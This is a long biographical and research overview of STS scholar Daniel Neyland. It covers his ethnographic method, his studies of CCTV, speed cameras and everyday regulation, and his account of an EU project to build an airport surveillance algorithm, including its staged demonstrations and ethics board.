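# Daniel Neyland: career and research in science and technology studies

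## Education, posts and ways of working

Daniel Neyland is a British social scientist who studies how people govern technologies and organisations and hold them to account. He is Professor of Digital Futures at the University of Bristol and academic co-director of the Bristol Digital Futures Institute, where researchers from several disciplines work with companies, charities and public bodies on digital technology. His field is science and technology studies (STS), the study of how people make and use scientific knowledge and technologies and how these gain authority in practice. He works mostly by ethnography, spending long periods in a setting, watching what people do and often joining in.

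Neyland's University of Bristol staff page, *Professor Daniel Neyland*, gives his interests as governance, accountability and ethics in science, technology and organisation. The subjects it lists include cement, signposts, parking, airports, waste, malaria vaccines and algorithms. His books cover CCTV, ethnographic method, the regulation of everyday life through ordinary objects, a surveillance algorithm, and the use of markets to solve public problems.

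### Education and posts

Neyland studied for his first degree at Trinity Hall, Cambridge, from 1993 to 1996, and for his doctorate at Brunel University from 1997 to 2000. These dates come from the author notes in two of his books, *Privacy, Surveillance and Public Trust* and *Organizational Ethnography*. The notes describe his education in almost identical words, so their agreement adds little support. Neither note gives the subject of his first degree or thesis, and the University of Bristol lists only a BA (Hons) and a PhD.

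At Brunel, Neyland worked in CRICT, the Centre for Research into Innovation, Culture and Technology. Steve Woolgar, a sociologist and leading figure in STS, directed the centre before he moved to Oxford in 2000 as Professor of Marketing, according to Saïd Business School's *Steve Woolgar*. Woolgar had made his name with *Laboratory Life*, a study of scientists at work written with the French sociologist Bruno Latour. From 1997 to 2002 he ran Virtual Society?, a £3 million programme of 22 British research projects on the social side of electronic technologies. So Neyland trained at a centre whose director was already studying new technologies by looking at what people did with them.

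Neyland and Woolgar were again at the same university when Neyland became a Senior Research Fellow at Oxford's Saïd Business School. Lancaster University's list of Neyland's publications includes a 2002 article they wrote together on accountability in an organisation's decision to buy a database. In 2013 they published *Mundane Governance*, on bins, speed cameras, airports and other ordinary means of regulation. The author notes do not name Neyland's doctoral supervisor, and their shared research centre does not show that it was Woolgar.

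Neyland held his Oxford post when *Privacy, surveillance and public trust* came out in 2006, but the notes do not include his starting date. He taught research methods at the business school and stayed until October 2008, then joined Lancaster University's Department of Organisation, Work and Technology. Lancaster describes the staff of the department, formerly called Behaviour in Organisations, as a mixture of psychologists, sociologists and specialists in areas such as information systems and employment relations.

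Two author notes give different ranks for Neyland at Lancaster. He is a Senior Lecturer in the note to Goold and Neyland's *New Directions in Surveillance and Privacy* (2009), but a former Lecturer in Lancaster's Management School in the note to *Mundane Governance*. The 2009 note is probably more reliable because it dates from his time in the post. The later one may use "lecturer" loosely or refer to a different stage of the appointment.

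By November 2013 he had moved to Goldsmiths, part of the University of London, as Reader in Sociology, a senior British rank just below professor. The record does not give the exact date of the move or of his promotion to professor, but the promotion must have come before 21 February 2017, when he gave his inaugural lecture as a professor. Goldsmiths' notice of the event, *Inaugural Lecture*, gives the talk's title as "This Is The Modern World?" and lists two colleagues, Vera Ehrenstein and Sveta Milyaeva, as co-authors. He was still Professor of Sociology at Goldsmiths when he published *The Everyday Life of an Algorithm* in 2019.

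He went to Bristol in September 2022 and became co-director of the Digital Futures Institute on 1 January 2023, for three years with an option to extend to five. In a short interview in the University of Bristol Business School's announcement, *Professor Daniel Neyland appointed as the new Bristol Digital Futures Institute (BDFI) Co-Director*, Neyland described his task as working with his fellow director, Dimitra Simeonidou of the university's Smart Internet Lab, to bring academics and outside partners together and develop projects on connectivity, smart technology and automated systems. He expected this to require new ways of working across disciplines, and the problems he wanted to take on included privacy, security and the future of the workplace. The institute dates from 2019 and had attracted £100 million in funding and support from Research England and other partners.

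He has worked for four universities, in a business or management school at three and in a sociology department at the fourth. Since his doctorate he has studied organisations using methods from sociology and anthropology, which is relevant to both kinds of department.

### Basic concepts

A busy post office can illustrate science and technology studies (STS) and ethnography, two terms used throughout Neyland's research. An STS researcher might start with the machine by the door that issues numbered tickets, and ask who chose its categories and what the staff do about customers who fit none of them. To study the branch ethnographically, the researcher would spend some months there, on both sides of the counter. In *Challenges of Organizational Ethnography*, Neyland (2016) describes the aim as finding out how a group operates, what it means to be a member, and how changes can affect the group.

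Ethnomethodology, founded by the American sociologist Harold Garfinkel, is the study of the methods people use to make sense of everyday situations together. For example, customers who have never met mostly know who is next even without a ticket machine. An ethnomethodologist studies how they work this out, perhaps by a glance, half a step forward, or asking "Were you before me?"

The distinction between accountability and account-ability also comes from Garfinkel's work. Accountability, in the usual sense, means having to answer to others for what one does and its effects. A branch manager who has to explain to an angry customer why only one counter was open is accountable in this sense. Account-ability, with a hyphen, means that people carry out ordinary actions in ways that competent others can observe, recognise and report for what they are. Someone who stands a pace behind the last customer,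 facing the counter, is visibly queuing. It is less clear whether someone leaning on the wall nearby with a phone is queuing.

An office can be accountable, in the sense of answering to others, without being "account-able", in the sense of acting in ways people can understand, and the reverse is also possible. It may publish long reports about a system whose workings make no sense to an outsider, or its staff may follow one another's actions perfectly well but never answer to anyone else. Neyland uses the hyphenated form in the title of a 2016 article on an algorithmic system, so the distinction matters in his work.

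*Daniel Neyland*, a biographical note for the Austrian festival Art Meets Radical Openness (AMRO), adds actor-network theory to Neyland's influences. This approach within STS traces what happens through both objects and people, without deciding in advance which of them matter. The note also mentions his interest in how objects, values and relationships "become of the world". He therefore studies the work people do to settle what a piece of rubbish or a market is, rather than taking the answer for granted.

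### *Organizational Ethnography*

Neyland's fullest statement of method is *Organizational Ethnography*, a book for students and newcomers to ethnography in firms, public bodies and other organisations. The Ex Libris listing dates the e-book to 15 November 2007, and the British Library's record also gives 2007, but Goldsmiths' record gives 2008. Neyland cites the book as 2008 in his 2016 chapter and as 2007 in a later article with Damian O'Doherty, *The Developments in Ethnographic Studies of Organizing* (2019). An e-book released in late 2007 and a printed edition dated 2008 would explain the difference.

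The chapters of *Organizational Ethnography* cover ten "sensibilities": strategy, knowledge, locations and access, field relations, time, observing and participating, supplementing, writing, ethics and exits. Neyland chose the word because he did not want to write a set of instructions, arguing that each setting is different and so is each experience of studying one. A sensibility is meant to help researchers think as they work, so that they can move between the day's practical problems and the study's general direction.

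Neyland begins with strategy. He says a researcher should collect some initial ideas before going in, but not as a step-by-step plan or a hypothesis to test. These ideas help in negotiating access, and the researcher can adapt or drop them as the work goes on, or stick to them stubbornly if the study comes under threat. Most ethnography is at least partly exploratory, he argues, so a rigid plan would commit the researcher to ideas formed before seeing the place.

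Neyland's first worked example is Richard Harper's 1998 study of the International Monetary Fund. Harper followed documents through the organisation and noted how different sections understood and used them. He went through what he called ritual inductions, events that members think a person must experience to understand the place. He also kept revising his reasons for observing and interviewing. Neyland concludes from Harper's work with documents that an ethnographer can centre a study on a thing or a process and learn about the people from what they do with it.

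Neyland warns that when researchers seek access to an organisation, a clear programme and set of questions may make it more receptive but may also limit what they are free to discover. He does not think there is a general answer. In the 2016 chapter, he points out that negotiating access can itself be informative, since the conditions an organisation sets on ethics may reveal its concerns.

Once inside, the ethnographer depends on other people. Neyland distinguishes key informants, who supply much of the material, from gatekeepers, who make introductions and help the researcher get from one place to another. Long contact can build enough trust for people to exchange relevant information, and the researcher also has to show that the study is rigorous and relevant or useful. If a few people supply most of the evidence, the researcher has to consider how far their position has shaped it.

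Observation raises a related difficulty, because the ethnographer moves between watching and taking part. Neyland's 2016 chapter closes a collection on maternal and child health and takes examples from it. Two researchers found that in small rooms their presence seemed more like an assessment of the people they were studying, and that larger rooms were easier. Another team filmed a postnatal ward at night so that no observer had to be there. Each choice changed the relations in the setting, which in turn changed the data.

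Ethnographers also disagree about what an observer can claim to know. Realist ethnographers take what they see as a more or less definitive version of events. In narrative ethnography, the account often rests on one notable informant and is one possible version among others. Reflexive ethnographers go further and hold that the reality in the text is not independent of the work of writing it. Neyland finds this scheme useful but does not think actual studies fit it neatly. His lighthearted rule for his own fieldwork is "If it's going well, enjoy it. If it's going badly, treat it ethnographically."

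Neyland describes three approaches to ethics. Researchers can follow fixed rules, apply general guidelines to each project, or treat ethics as an "accomplishment", which means drafting an outline specific to the setting and seeking agreement from academic peers, funders and ethics committees. This third approach leaves the most to the researcher's judgement. The host organisation may also have its own demands, including an agreement before the research starts.

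The final chapter is about leaving. The publisher's summary in the Goldsmiths record refers to negotiating an exit strategy, so an exit, like access, is something to arrange with others. This is harder because ethnographers develop their findings by going back and forth between old observations and new ones, and organisations often want results sooner than that allows.

Claire Grauer (2021), in a review titled *Organizational Ethnography*, counts 14 case studies in the book and recommends it for teaching, but not to readers who mainly want research tools. She finds the main arguments repetitive and the account of anthropological theory rather condensed. More seriously, she objects that Neyland discusses the usefulness of ethnography only briefly, in the conclusion, although people who do this work for organisations face the question all the time.

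The 2016 chapter discusses this at much greater length. Organisations that admit an ethnographer may expect findings for their own use as well as a study of them, and may misuse or ignore those findings. Neyland also takes up Woolgar's argument that users' needs rarely exist before researchers engage with them. If that is right, a researcher cannot simply ask an organisation what it needs and then supply it, so the two have to work out during the study what would be useful.

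### Main grants

Later in his career, Neyland spent three years in a European Union project to build a surveillance algorithm. He also worked on MISTS, a funded project on markets as solutions to public problems, and received an award from Sprite+, a British research network on security, privacy, identity and trust. The University of Bristol does not list the amount of the Sprite+ award, and AMRO's note on MISTS does not give the funder, dates or amount.

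| Project | Funder | Dates | Amount | Neyland's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance algorithm for transport hubs | European Union | Three years | – | Ethnographer inside the project |
| MISTS | – | – | – | Principal Investigator |
| AI Development Best Practice Tool | Sprite+ | 1 December 2025 to 31 August 2026 | – | Principal Investigator |

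## Observing surveillance and everyday regulation

Before he joined the project to build a surveillance algorithm, Neyland mostly studied systems already running, including town-centre cameras, speed cameras, recycling schemes and an airport. He looked at how the people in charge decided what they were seeing, and at who could question them.

### CCTV in British town centres

When Neyland published *Privacy, Surveillance and Public Trust* in March 2006, many British town centres had closed-circuit television (CCTV) cameras that recorded day and night. Sociologists and criminologists often compared them to the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's 1787 design for prisons, factories, workhouses and asylums. Inmates could not tell whether an inspector at the centre of the building was watching them, so they had to behave as if he always was. In *CCTV Beyond Penal Modernism*, Norris and McCahill cite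 one study that calls the cameras an "electronic panopticon" and another that compares them to "a device of total surveillance in a rationally ordered society".

Control-room staff see much less than this comparison implies. According to *CCTV and the Social Structuring of Surveillance*, a city-centre system with 20 cameras takes in 43 million pictures a day, or 25 a second from each camera. Operators cannot look at them all, and the paper examines whom they choose to watch and by what criteria. Neyland was more interested in how something on screen comes to seem worth a second look and what people then say about it.

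One of his main examples was young people standing still. In *Moving images*, Neyland (2006) argues that stillness becomes noticeable because people expect movement, and that observers then judge motive, intent and moral standing from it. Teenagers waiting for a friend may look the same as teenagers waiting to steal a bicycle, so observers have to draw on something besides the picture. Each judgement also helps maintain the boundary between normal movement and suspicious stillness. The book has a chapter on the same subject, "Who are these kids and why are they standing still?"

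*The accomplishment of spatial adequacy*, a second article from 2006, examines how CCTV systems account for the town centre. In ethnomethodology, an account is adequate if it is good enough for other people to recognise the place and what is going on there. Neyland looks at how such accounts deal with the ordinary flow of people through a town and with incidents that stand out as needing an explanation. He offers this as an alternative to "panoptic renditions" of CCTV. The inspector in the Panopticon has power because of his position, whereas Neyland's camera staff have to do a good deal of work before they can see anything in particular.

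Research like this can show how a group of teenagers turns into a possible incident. To find out how often that happens across Britain, or whether cameras reduce crime, researchers would instead need figures from many towns, with and without cameras, and from before and after installation.

### The story of Mr B

In the book, Neyland also follows images after they leave the control room. He first told the story of a man he calls Mr B in a journal article, *Closed-Circuits of Interaction* (2004), and returned to it in a chapter titled "We Sold Pictures of a Man Cutting His Hands Off For Entertainment Purposes". The quotation marks are Neyland's own and suggest that somebody involved said the sentence, perhaps as an admission or perhaps in protest at how others had described what they did.

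In the sentence, Mr B is only the man whom the camera recorded injuring himself, and "we" are the people who sold the footage, which became entertainment. The same pictures could mean different things depending on who held them. An operator watching live could see a reason to send help, while a buyer saw material for an audience.

Neyland later wrote about this kind of control with Catelijne Coopmans, then at the National University of Singapore. In *Visual accountability* (2013), they argue that keeping the images can allow an organisation to hold others to account without answering for itself. They do not discuss Mr B, but the point fits his case. They add that an image's standing as evidence depends on who can ask where it came from, who made it and whether it shows what its owner claims.

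### Questioning the evidence

From 2005 to 2009, Neyland followed a case through the media in which the police lost control of an image. On 22 July 2005, firearms officers shot Jean Charles de Menezes, an electrician on his way to work, seven times in the head on a London Underground train. They had mistaken him for Hussain Osman, whom police wanted to question about failed bombings the day before. When the Metropolitan Police later stood trial under health and safety law, the defence produced a composite picture of the two men's faces to show how easily anyone could have confused them.

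The prosecution claimed that someone had stretched or resized the picture. Its forensic expert had tried and failed to recreate it in Microsoft PowerPoint, and de Menezes's face appeared brighter and less distinct than in the original photograph, especially around the left nostril and chin. The defence dismissed the PowerPoint test as a "pseudo-scientific exercise". Neyland and Coopmans do not try to settle who was right. They examine how the defence, having introduced the picture to excuse the officers' mistake, then had to answer questions about the picture itself. Their quotations from the trial come from a single report in the *Guardian*, so they are analysing press coverage rather than doing courtroom ethnography.

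Researchers studied speed cameras by observing and interviewing people in 10 Safety Camera Partnerships over two and a half years, with a grant from Britain's Economic and Social Research Council. These were regional bodies that could include police, highways agencies, local authorities and health trusts. The government had started them as a pilot scheme in 2000, after critics complained that nobody regulated the cameras and that their main purpose was to raise money. In five years the scheme grew from eight Partnerships to 38, with 4,500 fixed cameras and 1,000 mobile ones.

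Until 2007–8, each Partnership had to send a national board an annual plan with its costs, proposed camera sites and expected income from penalties. If a driver contested a penalty in court and lost, the court kept the money, so Partnerships wanted drivers to pay without a dispute. Staff called their success at this the "flash to cash" rate.

The Partnerships encouraged payment partly by withholding the photograph. Many sent it only to drivers who asked, although the notice promised that photographic evidence "WILL" support the allegation in court. The notice described at length how to pay and the penalties for not paying, but put the right of appeal in an obscure corner. Most drivers thus accepted a picture they had not seen. A driver who asked to see it could go on to question the organisation that had taken it, and the Partnership might lose its income.

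This is strong evidence of how the system discouraged questions, because it connects the wording of the notices to a financial rule and to what staff said about their work. The evidence about drivers is weaker. Neyland and Coopmans say that relatively few drivers asked for their photographs but give no figure, and they do not try to find out how many of those who paid had good grounds to object.

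Their third case comes from Coopmans's 12 months of fieldwork in 2002 and 2003 with a project on software for breast-screening images. If a feature on a mammogram was neither clearly benign nor clearly malignant, radiologists ordered a biopsy rather than trying to settle the question by eye. The planned software would search a database for, say, the ten most similar earlier cases, so that radiologists could see how many had turned out to be cancer. Two radiologists advising the project said they lacked time for this and doubted the need for it. They might also have to explain why they had accepted or rejected a match, without knowing why the software had chosen it.

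In all three cases, people have to work out whom they answer to. This was already the theme of *Accountability in Action* (Neyland and Woolgar, 2002), the article on the database purchase. According to Neyland and Coopmans, its argument is that everyday work of this kind depends on identifying the relevant audiences. An auditor and the staff who will use a database may want different explanations of the same purchase. The Partnerships likewise had to satisfy both a national board and the drivers they fined, and they gave the board much more to examine.

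### Mundane reason

If a driver goes to court, a police officer might say the car was travelling at 60 miles per hour, while the driver says 30. The court assumes that the car had one real speed and that something is wrong with one of the accounts. Perhaps the officer measured a different car, or the driver misread the speedometer or is lying.

The American sociologist Melvin Pollner, who studied exchanges in traffic courts, called this way of thinking "mundane reason". According to an essay on his work by Michael Lynch of Cornell University, Pollner defined it as an "incorrigible presumption of a real world" that is implicit in everyday conduct. "Incorrigible" here means that people keep the presumption whatever the evidence.

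Heritage and Clayman (2012), in *Melvin Pollner*, explain the term with an example that Pollner took from the philosopher Douglas Gasking. If you put seven objects with five and count 11, you say that you miscounted or that somebody took one while you were not looking, rather than decide that 7 + 5 is no longer 12. Pollner also drew on E. E. Evans-Pritchard's study of the Azande, who consulted an oracle by giving poison to chickens. When events contradicted the oracle, they said that the poison was too old or that someone had broken a taboo, and still believed the oracle was infallible. Pollner found the same kind of reasoning in law courts and in science, although most writers after Evans-Pritchard thought modern Western societies reasoned differently.

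Mundane reason can also make a dispute impossible to settle. In an example from Heritage and Clayman, a man tells his companion that people are following them. She says he is imagining it, so he accuses her of being in league with the followers, and she sends him to a doctor. Each now has a reason to discount anything the other says. Pollner called this a "reality disjuncture". More evidence will not end it, because both can explain the evidence away. To end it, one of them has to stop treating their own experience as the final test.

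People can explain away pictures, as the de Menezes trial showed, so a speed-camera photograph may not settle a dispute between an officer and a driver, even though it doesn't depend on either one's memory. The Partnerships avoided this difficulty by making drivers less likely to offer a second account.

### Bins, bottles and speed limits

Lynch sees Pollner as a forerunner of the later interest in "ontologies", or how people settle what things are, in social studies of science. *Mundane Governance* also addresses this subject. Woolgar and Neyland argue in the book that deciding what an ordinary object is is already political, well before anyone obeys or breaks a rule about it. They draw on fieldwork on waste, traffic and airports from 2004 to 2006.

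Woolgar and Neyland studied waste regulation by visiting a local waste management centre and observing kerbside recycling collections. To regulate rubbish, a council has to divide it into types and connect each recycling box to a household. Woolgar and Neyland call this kind of combination a "governance pair"; other examples are a car and its driver, or an air passenger and a sharp object. The connection lets officials ask the person about the object, which they can't do if nobody knows whose it is. This helps to explain the outcry over new wheelie bins with microchips for weighing household rubbish, since a chip would link the bin much more closely to the people who filled it.

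Speed cameras complicate the traffic-court example. The car may have only one speed, but officials decide where to put the camera and what speed triggers a penalty. Those decisions partly determine who counts as a speeding driver, even if the camera measures perfectly.

At a London airport, Woolgar and Neyland compared managers' accounts of passengers with passengers' own accounts, and observed people as they queued, checked in, shopped and boarded. The same bottle of water can be an ordinary drink in one part of the building and a possible weapon in the next because of signs, staff and its route through the airport. The managers also had a commercial reason for wanting passengers to get rid of liquids and sharp objects before they reached security, since this would give passengers more time in the shops.

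The bottle is the book's clearest example of how an ordinary object comes to govern what people do. Woolgar and Neyland examine how it comes to count as a particular kind of object, rather than starting by treating it as an actor in its own right, as some STS researchers would. They also look at disruptions, such as a failure of traffic lights, when people have to sort out arrangements they normally take for granted.

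In its chapter on compliance, "Does Mundane Governance Work?", *Mundane Governance* addresses the question by examining how officials manage compliance and re-educate speeding drivers. Ten Partnerships and one airport are good places to learn how regulation operates, but studying them does not establish whether drivers slow down and fewer people die, which a transport department would probably also want to know.

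The book also examines biometric identity cards. In a trial of the cards, the stored data did not always match the cardholder's body. The British identity card scheme is also the subject of a chapter in the collection that Goold and Neyland edited in 2009, whose contributors come from fields as different as law and literary analysis. One catalogue credits the chapter to Whitley, Neyland and Goold, probably because it counted the volume's editors as authors, but the London School of Economics, where Edgar Whitley worked, lists him alone. *Perceptions of government technology, surveillance and privacy* (Whitley, 2009) examines how people regarded the scheme rather than what happened when cards were matched to bodies.

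Woolgar and Neyland contrast their approach with work on "governmentality", which draws on the French philosopher Michel Foucault to study how governing shapes the people it governs. They argue that this work makes power seem to operate too smoothly and treats people as "cultural dopes", with little room for resistance or irony. Carol Bacchi, who works on policy in Foucault's tradition, objects to this in a 2017 post also called *Mundane Governance*. She welcomes the book's attention to how practices make objects what they are. But she argues that governmentality scholars claim only that government encourages certain ways of being, not that it determines who people become. She adds that Woolgar and Neyland rarely mention power, and treat it only as power over someone when they do, although power can also produce the kinds of people a government wants.

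The speed-camera study partly supports Bacchi. Neyland and Coopmans describe how penalty notices "configured" drivers as people who had been speeding and ought to pay, which is close to what she means by productive power. But some drivers did not accept this and asked for the photograph, and the staff's worry about them is hard to reconcile with an account in which control works smoothly. Bacchi also complains that Woolgar and Neyland say it is worth asking how far researchers help to make the realities they describe, but do not pursue the question. This complaint is harder to answer from the fieldwork.

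## Three years inside a project building a surveillance algorithm

Because of Neyland's research on surveillance, someone preparing a bid for European research money e-mailed to ask him to join a project to build a "smart" and "ethical" video system for an airport and a railway station. The system would use algorithms, which are ordered sets of steps for solving a problem, to pick out the few moments of footage that security staff needed to see. The European Union granted the project €2.8 million under its Seventh Framework Programme (grant 261653). Neyland stayed for three years and wrote about them in *The Everyday Life of an Algorithm*.

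Neyland gives the partners pseudonyms in the book. Consultor, a Spanish consultancy, ran the project. SkyPort owned and operated two large city airports, StateTrack was a state railway, and TechFirm was a large technology company. The computer scientists came from University 1 in Britain and University 2 in Poland, and had worked on such systems for more than a decade.

Consultor had written three ethical aims into the bid. The system would show operators only relevant images, automatically delete the rest (perhaps 95% of all footage), and involve no new algorithms or surveillance networks. The first two aims depended on software that could distinguish relevant footage from irrelevant footage. If it made mistakes, the system would show operators irrelevant images or delete relevant ones.

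The coordinator wanted Neyland to review the system's ethics. He replied that nobody could say at the outset, or entirely from outside, what the ethical problems of an unfinished system would be. He argued that waiting to see its consequences would mean waiting until the designers had made most of their decisions. He proposed to study the team and raise questions as they worked. The partners still wondered how someone inside the project could give an outside assessment, so he offered to set up an ethics board of people from outside the project. In his 2016 article *Bearing Account-able Witness to the Ethical Algorithmic System*, he adds that the project paid for his work but that the team did not shape his results.

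### The abandoned-luggage rule

SkyPort and StateTrack worked with the computer scientists to choose three kinds of event for the system to detect: people moving the wrong way, people entering a forbidden area, and abandoned luggage. The computer scientists considered abandoned luggage the hardest to detect.

The luggage rule has an IF…THEN form. The system sends an alert if an object in the area is luggage, it is separate from a person, the two are more than a set distance apart, and they stay apart for longer than a set time. Neyland mentions 2 or 10 metres as possible distances, and 30 seconds or one minute as possible times.

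If the limits are 10 metres and one minute, a passenger can leave her suitcase by a bench, walk to a café 15 metres away and return after 40 seconds without triggering an alert. If she is still queuing a minute after passing the 10-metre mark, the system alerts the operators. With limits of 2 metres and 30 seconds, she could trigger an alert by stepping across to read a departure board. Whoever chooses the limits therefore partly decides who has done something suspicious.

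### What the rule needed

The computer scientists at first talked about "dropping" existing algorithms into the system. But the rule works only if something else has already found a suitcase and its owner and measured the distance between them.

To find objects, the team used a standard technique called background subtraction. They mapped the fixed parts of the building while it was empty, and the software removed these from each picture. Anything left over might be a person or a bag. They had to update the map whenever the building changed, such as when a shop got a new front.

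The computer scientists also modelled the outlines of people, luggage, cleaners' trolleys and signposts. The software compared about 200 features of each leftover shape with these models and gave it a class such as "human-shaped object" or "luggage-shaped object". The scientists ruled out recognising faces, irises or ways of walking, partly because passengers would have had to stand still for several seconds. They joked about rebuilding the airport with higher ceilings, consistent lighting and narrow passages.

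To detect people moving the wrong way or entering a forbidden area, the software only had to draw a rectangle, or "bounding box", around each person and record its size, speed and direction. A rectangle was too crude to show when someone had parted from a suitcase, so for luggage the software traced a closer outline, which took more computing power.

Distance was another problem, because 10 metres of floor takes up fewer pixels the further it is from the camera. The team measured the space in front of each camera and used eleven conversion coefficients, including the camera's angle and zoom, to turn pixels into centimetres.

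Finally, the rule needed operators. Under the first design, they would get text alerts instead of a bank of screens. Clicking on an alert would bring up a few seconds of video, which they could mark as relevant or irrelevant. The operators and their managers objected at once that a picture of a suitcase was little use to them unless they knew who had left it and where that person had gone.

University 1 therefore added software that used common paths through the building, walking speeds and the sizes of bounding boxes to estimate where a person had been. For instance, if two cameras were 30 metres apart and someone walked at 1.5 metres a second, the software searched for a box of the right size on the other camera about 20 seconds earlier. It then showed possible matches for an operator to accept or reject.

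This solved the operators' problem but partly undermined the ethical aims. To show the operators less video, the system had to measure everyone's size, speed and direction, including people who had done nothing to attract attention.

### Live tests and demonstrations

The first problem was that the software wrongly identified glare from shiny surfaces at the airport, such as the floor, as abandoned luggage, so the computer scientists had to change code they had expected to reuse. They called this "learning", and it took tens of hours of running video through the system.

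A live test at the airport went much worse. Operators using the existing cameras said they would normally flag about six suspicious items in six hours. The team ran the new system for six hours before the operators arrived, hoping to show that it worked at least as well. It produced 2,654 alerts, or about one every eight seconds.

The computer scientists subtracted the six expected alerts from the total and assumed that the rest, around 2,648, were wrong. Nobody checked every alert, and it is unclear from the count whether the system found the items that operators would have flagged. Even so, no security team could investigate an alert every eight seconds.

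When the team later checked a random sample, the supposed luggage included reflective surfaces, sections of wall, a couple embracing and a person studying a departure board. The walls were a particular problem because the background map should have removed them. In another test image, a person's body did not stand out from the background, so the software detected only the head. It mistook this small shape for a whole person far away and placed that person in a forbidden area.

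The test also cast doubt on demonstrations Neyland had already given to academics, data protection officers, politicians and civil liberties groups. He had shown them recordings in which project members acted out suspicious behaviour and the system responded correctly. He had told them the footage was recorded, and believed it gave a more or less realistic picture of what the system could do. He learned only afterwards how much the results depended on a high camera angle, steady lighting, a floor that did not shine and a suitable frame rate.

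The project's funders were due to see a demonstration soon. At a tense meeting, one computer scientist suggested using recorded data, and nobody replied. He then asked the coordinator, "do you want to tell the truth?" After another silence, the coordinator proposed a recorded and "idealised" demonstration for the railway station, with the explanation that there was not enough time to switch the system from the airport. The team could choose favourable footage and keep recording the system's responses until they were right.

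The airport demonstration had to be live, so the team controlled almost everything else. They chose a quiet time of day and discussed which bag would work best. They tried wrapping one in yellow paper to make it stand out, but this did not help. Eventually they found one small area where the rule worked reliably, and discussed marking it with tape that the camera would not pick up. An airport employee in ordinary clothes spent two days practising how to leave the bag there naturally.

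At the last planning meeting, Neyland objected that this did not fit well with accountability and transparency. The team agreed to tell the funders that the man worked for the airport and that the scene was staged, and to give him his instructions in front of them. Neyland thinks this perhaps restored "a degree of integrity". He does not describe a similar disclosure about the station recordings, where it would have been even harder for the funders to see what the team had left out.

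### The ethics board

Neyland needed a way for people outside the project to question a system that kept changing. He proposed first to study its account-ability, in Garfinkel's hyphenated sense: how it made sense of a scene, what it passed to operators and what they could do with it. He would then explain this to outsiders, who could ask questions on behalf of the people the system would film. He preferred this to a formal audit, which would have described the system at one moment and left out the experiments and disagreements. In March 2013 alone, the team exchanged 114 e-mails and held four long conference calls about getting the components to work together.

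The ethics board had seven members: a Member of the European Parliament who was working on new data protection law, representatives of two national data protection authorities, two academics specialising in privacy, and two members of civil liberties groups. It met three times, first about ten months into the project. Its minutes were public, and Neyland took its questions back to the team.

At the first meeting, the data protection officers asked whether the system needed a lot of earlier data, whether it profiled people, and how long it would keep a tagged suspect's features. In response, the computer scientists left out any means of loading earlier data, such as a person's measurements, and designed the system to delete measurements along with the video.

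The board kept returning to two other questions without settling them. One was how far the team could alter an old algorithm before it became a new one, which the bid had ruled out. The other was how many extra measurements the system could produce before the project broke its promise to reduce data.

One data protection officer also asked about Neyland, the assessor: "What is Daniel's role? How can he ensure he remains impartial?" The board had expected something like an expert verdict from him, but he felt he could offer only a partial view. He was also describing the system to the people who would judge it, so his choice of details might make it look better or worse.

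Neyland responded by bringing more people and evidence into the meetings, including the computer scientists, the system's future users, the technology and its deletion records. He calls this "distributed witnessing". It made the board less dependent on his word and let members hear people disagree. But it could not guarantee impartiality, since the project still supplied most of the witnesses and evidence. An honest witness can also pass on a misleading picture, as Neyland did with the recorded demonstrations.

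### Deletion and the sales plan

Ordinary deletion often removes only the route to a file and leaves the data behind. The computer scientists thought this was good enough, but Consultor, with the board's support, wanted the system to overwrite the footage. Neyland suggested doing so every 24 hours, in line with Italian data protection principles. A log would list what the system had deleted, so an administrator could check it.

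In live tests at the airport, the system left some "orphan frames" of video behind, and the log recorded repeated partial failures. The team could delete whole files by the insecure method or corrupt them by hand, but could not make secure deletion work automatically. The log was useful as evidence, but it was not the proof of success that Consultor had wanted to offer customers.

Consultor then wrote an "Exploitation Report" for investors. It forecast that the market for video surveillance analysis would grow by 15.6% a year between 2010 and 2016, and presented 44 competitors' products as inferior. It promoted the system as a way to comply with new European data protection rules and cut storage costs, but left out the test results. Both selling points relied on deletion, which had not worked properly.

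### Power and opacity

Neyland argues against an "algorithmic drama" in which algorithms run people's lives and nobody can see how. In the 2016 article he quotes the sociologist Scott Lash's claim that "power is increasingly in the algorithm", but doubts that an algorithm holds power by itself. He finds it more useful to think of power as operating through relations, an idea associated with Foucault. In this project, those included the relations between software, cameras, engineers and guards.

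He developed the point with Norma Möllers in a special issue introduced by Beer's (2017) *The social power of algorithms*. Neyland and Möllers (2016), in *Algorithmic IF … THEN rules and the conditions and consequences of power*, argue that an algorithm succeeds only if its conditions and consequences both come about, and that bringing them about takes work. For the luggage rule, the software has to recognise a suitcase, and somebody has to act on the alert. At the airport, even recognising a suitcase required a map, a set of models, many measurements and, for the funders, a carefully placed bag.

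This is good evidence against the idea that a rule has effects by itself. It is weaker evidence that algorithmic systems lack power, because a faulty system can still affect people. If SkyPort had put this one into service, guards might have questioned the embracing couple, or operators might have begun to ignore alerts, including accurate ones. In the staged demonstration, the employee adapted to the software by learning to put the bag where the rule would work.

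Bucher (2018), in *If…Then*, argues that algorithms are political because their sorting and ranking help make the world appear in certain ways rather than others. Neyland's account is compatible with this, since the airport software made a couple appear as a suitcase. But one of Bucher's cases, Facebook's news feed, was already in use, while Neyland studied a system still in testing. Neyland's case is therefore better for learning how engineers try to make an algorithm work than for judging what a successful one does to people.

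Neyland can answer the charge of opacity by pointing to the luggage rule, which he prints in his book and which is easy to follow. But he saw the rule because the project invited him in, and a passenger walking under the cameras would have had no such access. He also recognises that companies may keep algorithms secret to protect their value. His stronger point is that publishing the rule would not have been enough, because readers could not have learned from it that shiny floors were a problem.

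### Hand-written rules and learned models

Engineers wrote the airport system's luggage rule and designed its models of people and bags by hand. Image-recognition systems now commonly learn from large collections of pictures instead, without anyone specifying what a suitcase looks like. The airport system did use a learning algorithm to reconstruct routes, but people could read its most important rule.

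Lazar (2024), in *Automatic Authorities*, argues that many of the same ethical and political issues arise whether a system uses deep neural networks, simple statistics or old-fashioned symbolic reasoning. Much of Neyland's case fits this view. A company that uses machine learning to detect luggage still has to decide how long a bag may be left unattended, what operators will see and how to prove that it has deleted the footage. It can also still stage a demonstration at a quiet time with a bag that is easy to detect.

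Neyland's findings about opacity are harder to apply to models trained on data. When the airport software mistook a head for a distant person, the team could trace the error from poor contrast to a small shape to the wrong location. In a neural network, the cause may lie in millions of numerical settings that nobody can read as a series of steps. An ethnographer could still learn how the engineers chose their training pictures and tested the results, but might not find out why the network made a particular mistake. Writers who stress opacity therefore have a stronger case with trained models than with the system Neyland studied.

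The 2,654 alerts are also not evidence of how accurate a learned detector would be. They came from one six-hour test at one airport, and a different system might handle glare and walls much better. To find out, an ethics board would need results from ordinary cameras on busy days, which the experts at Neyland's first demonstrations did not have.

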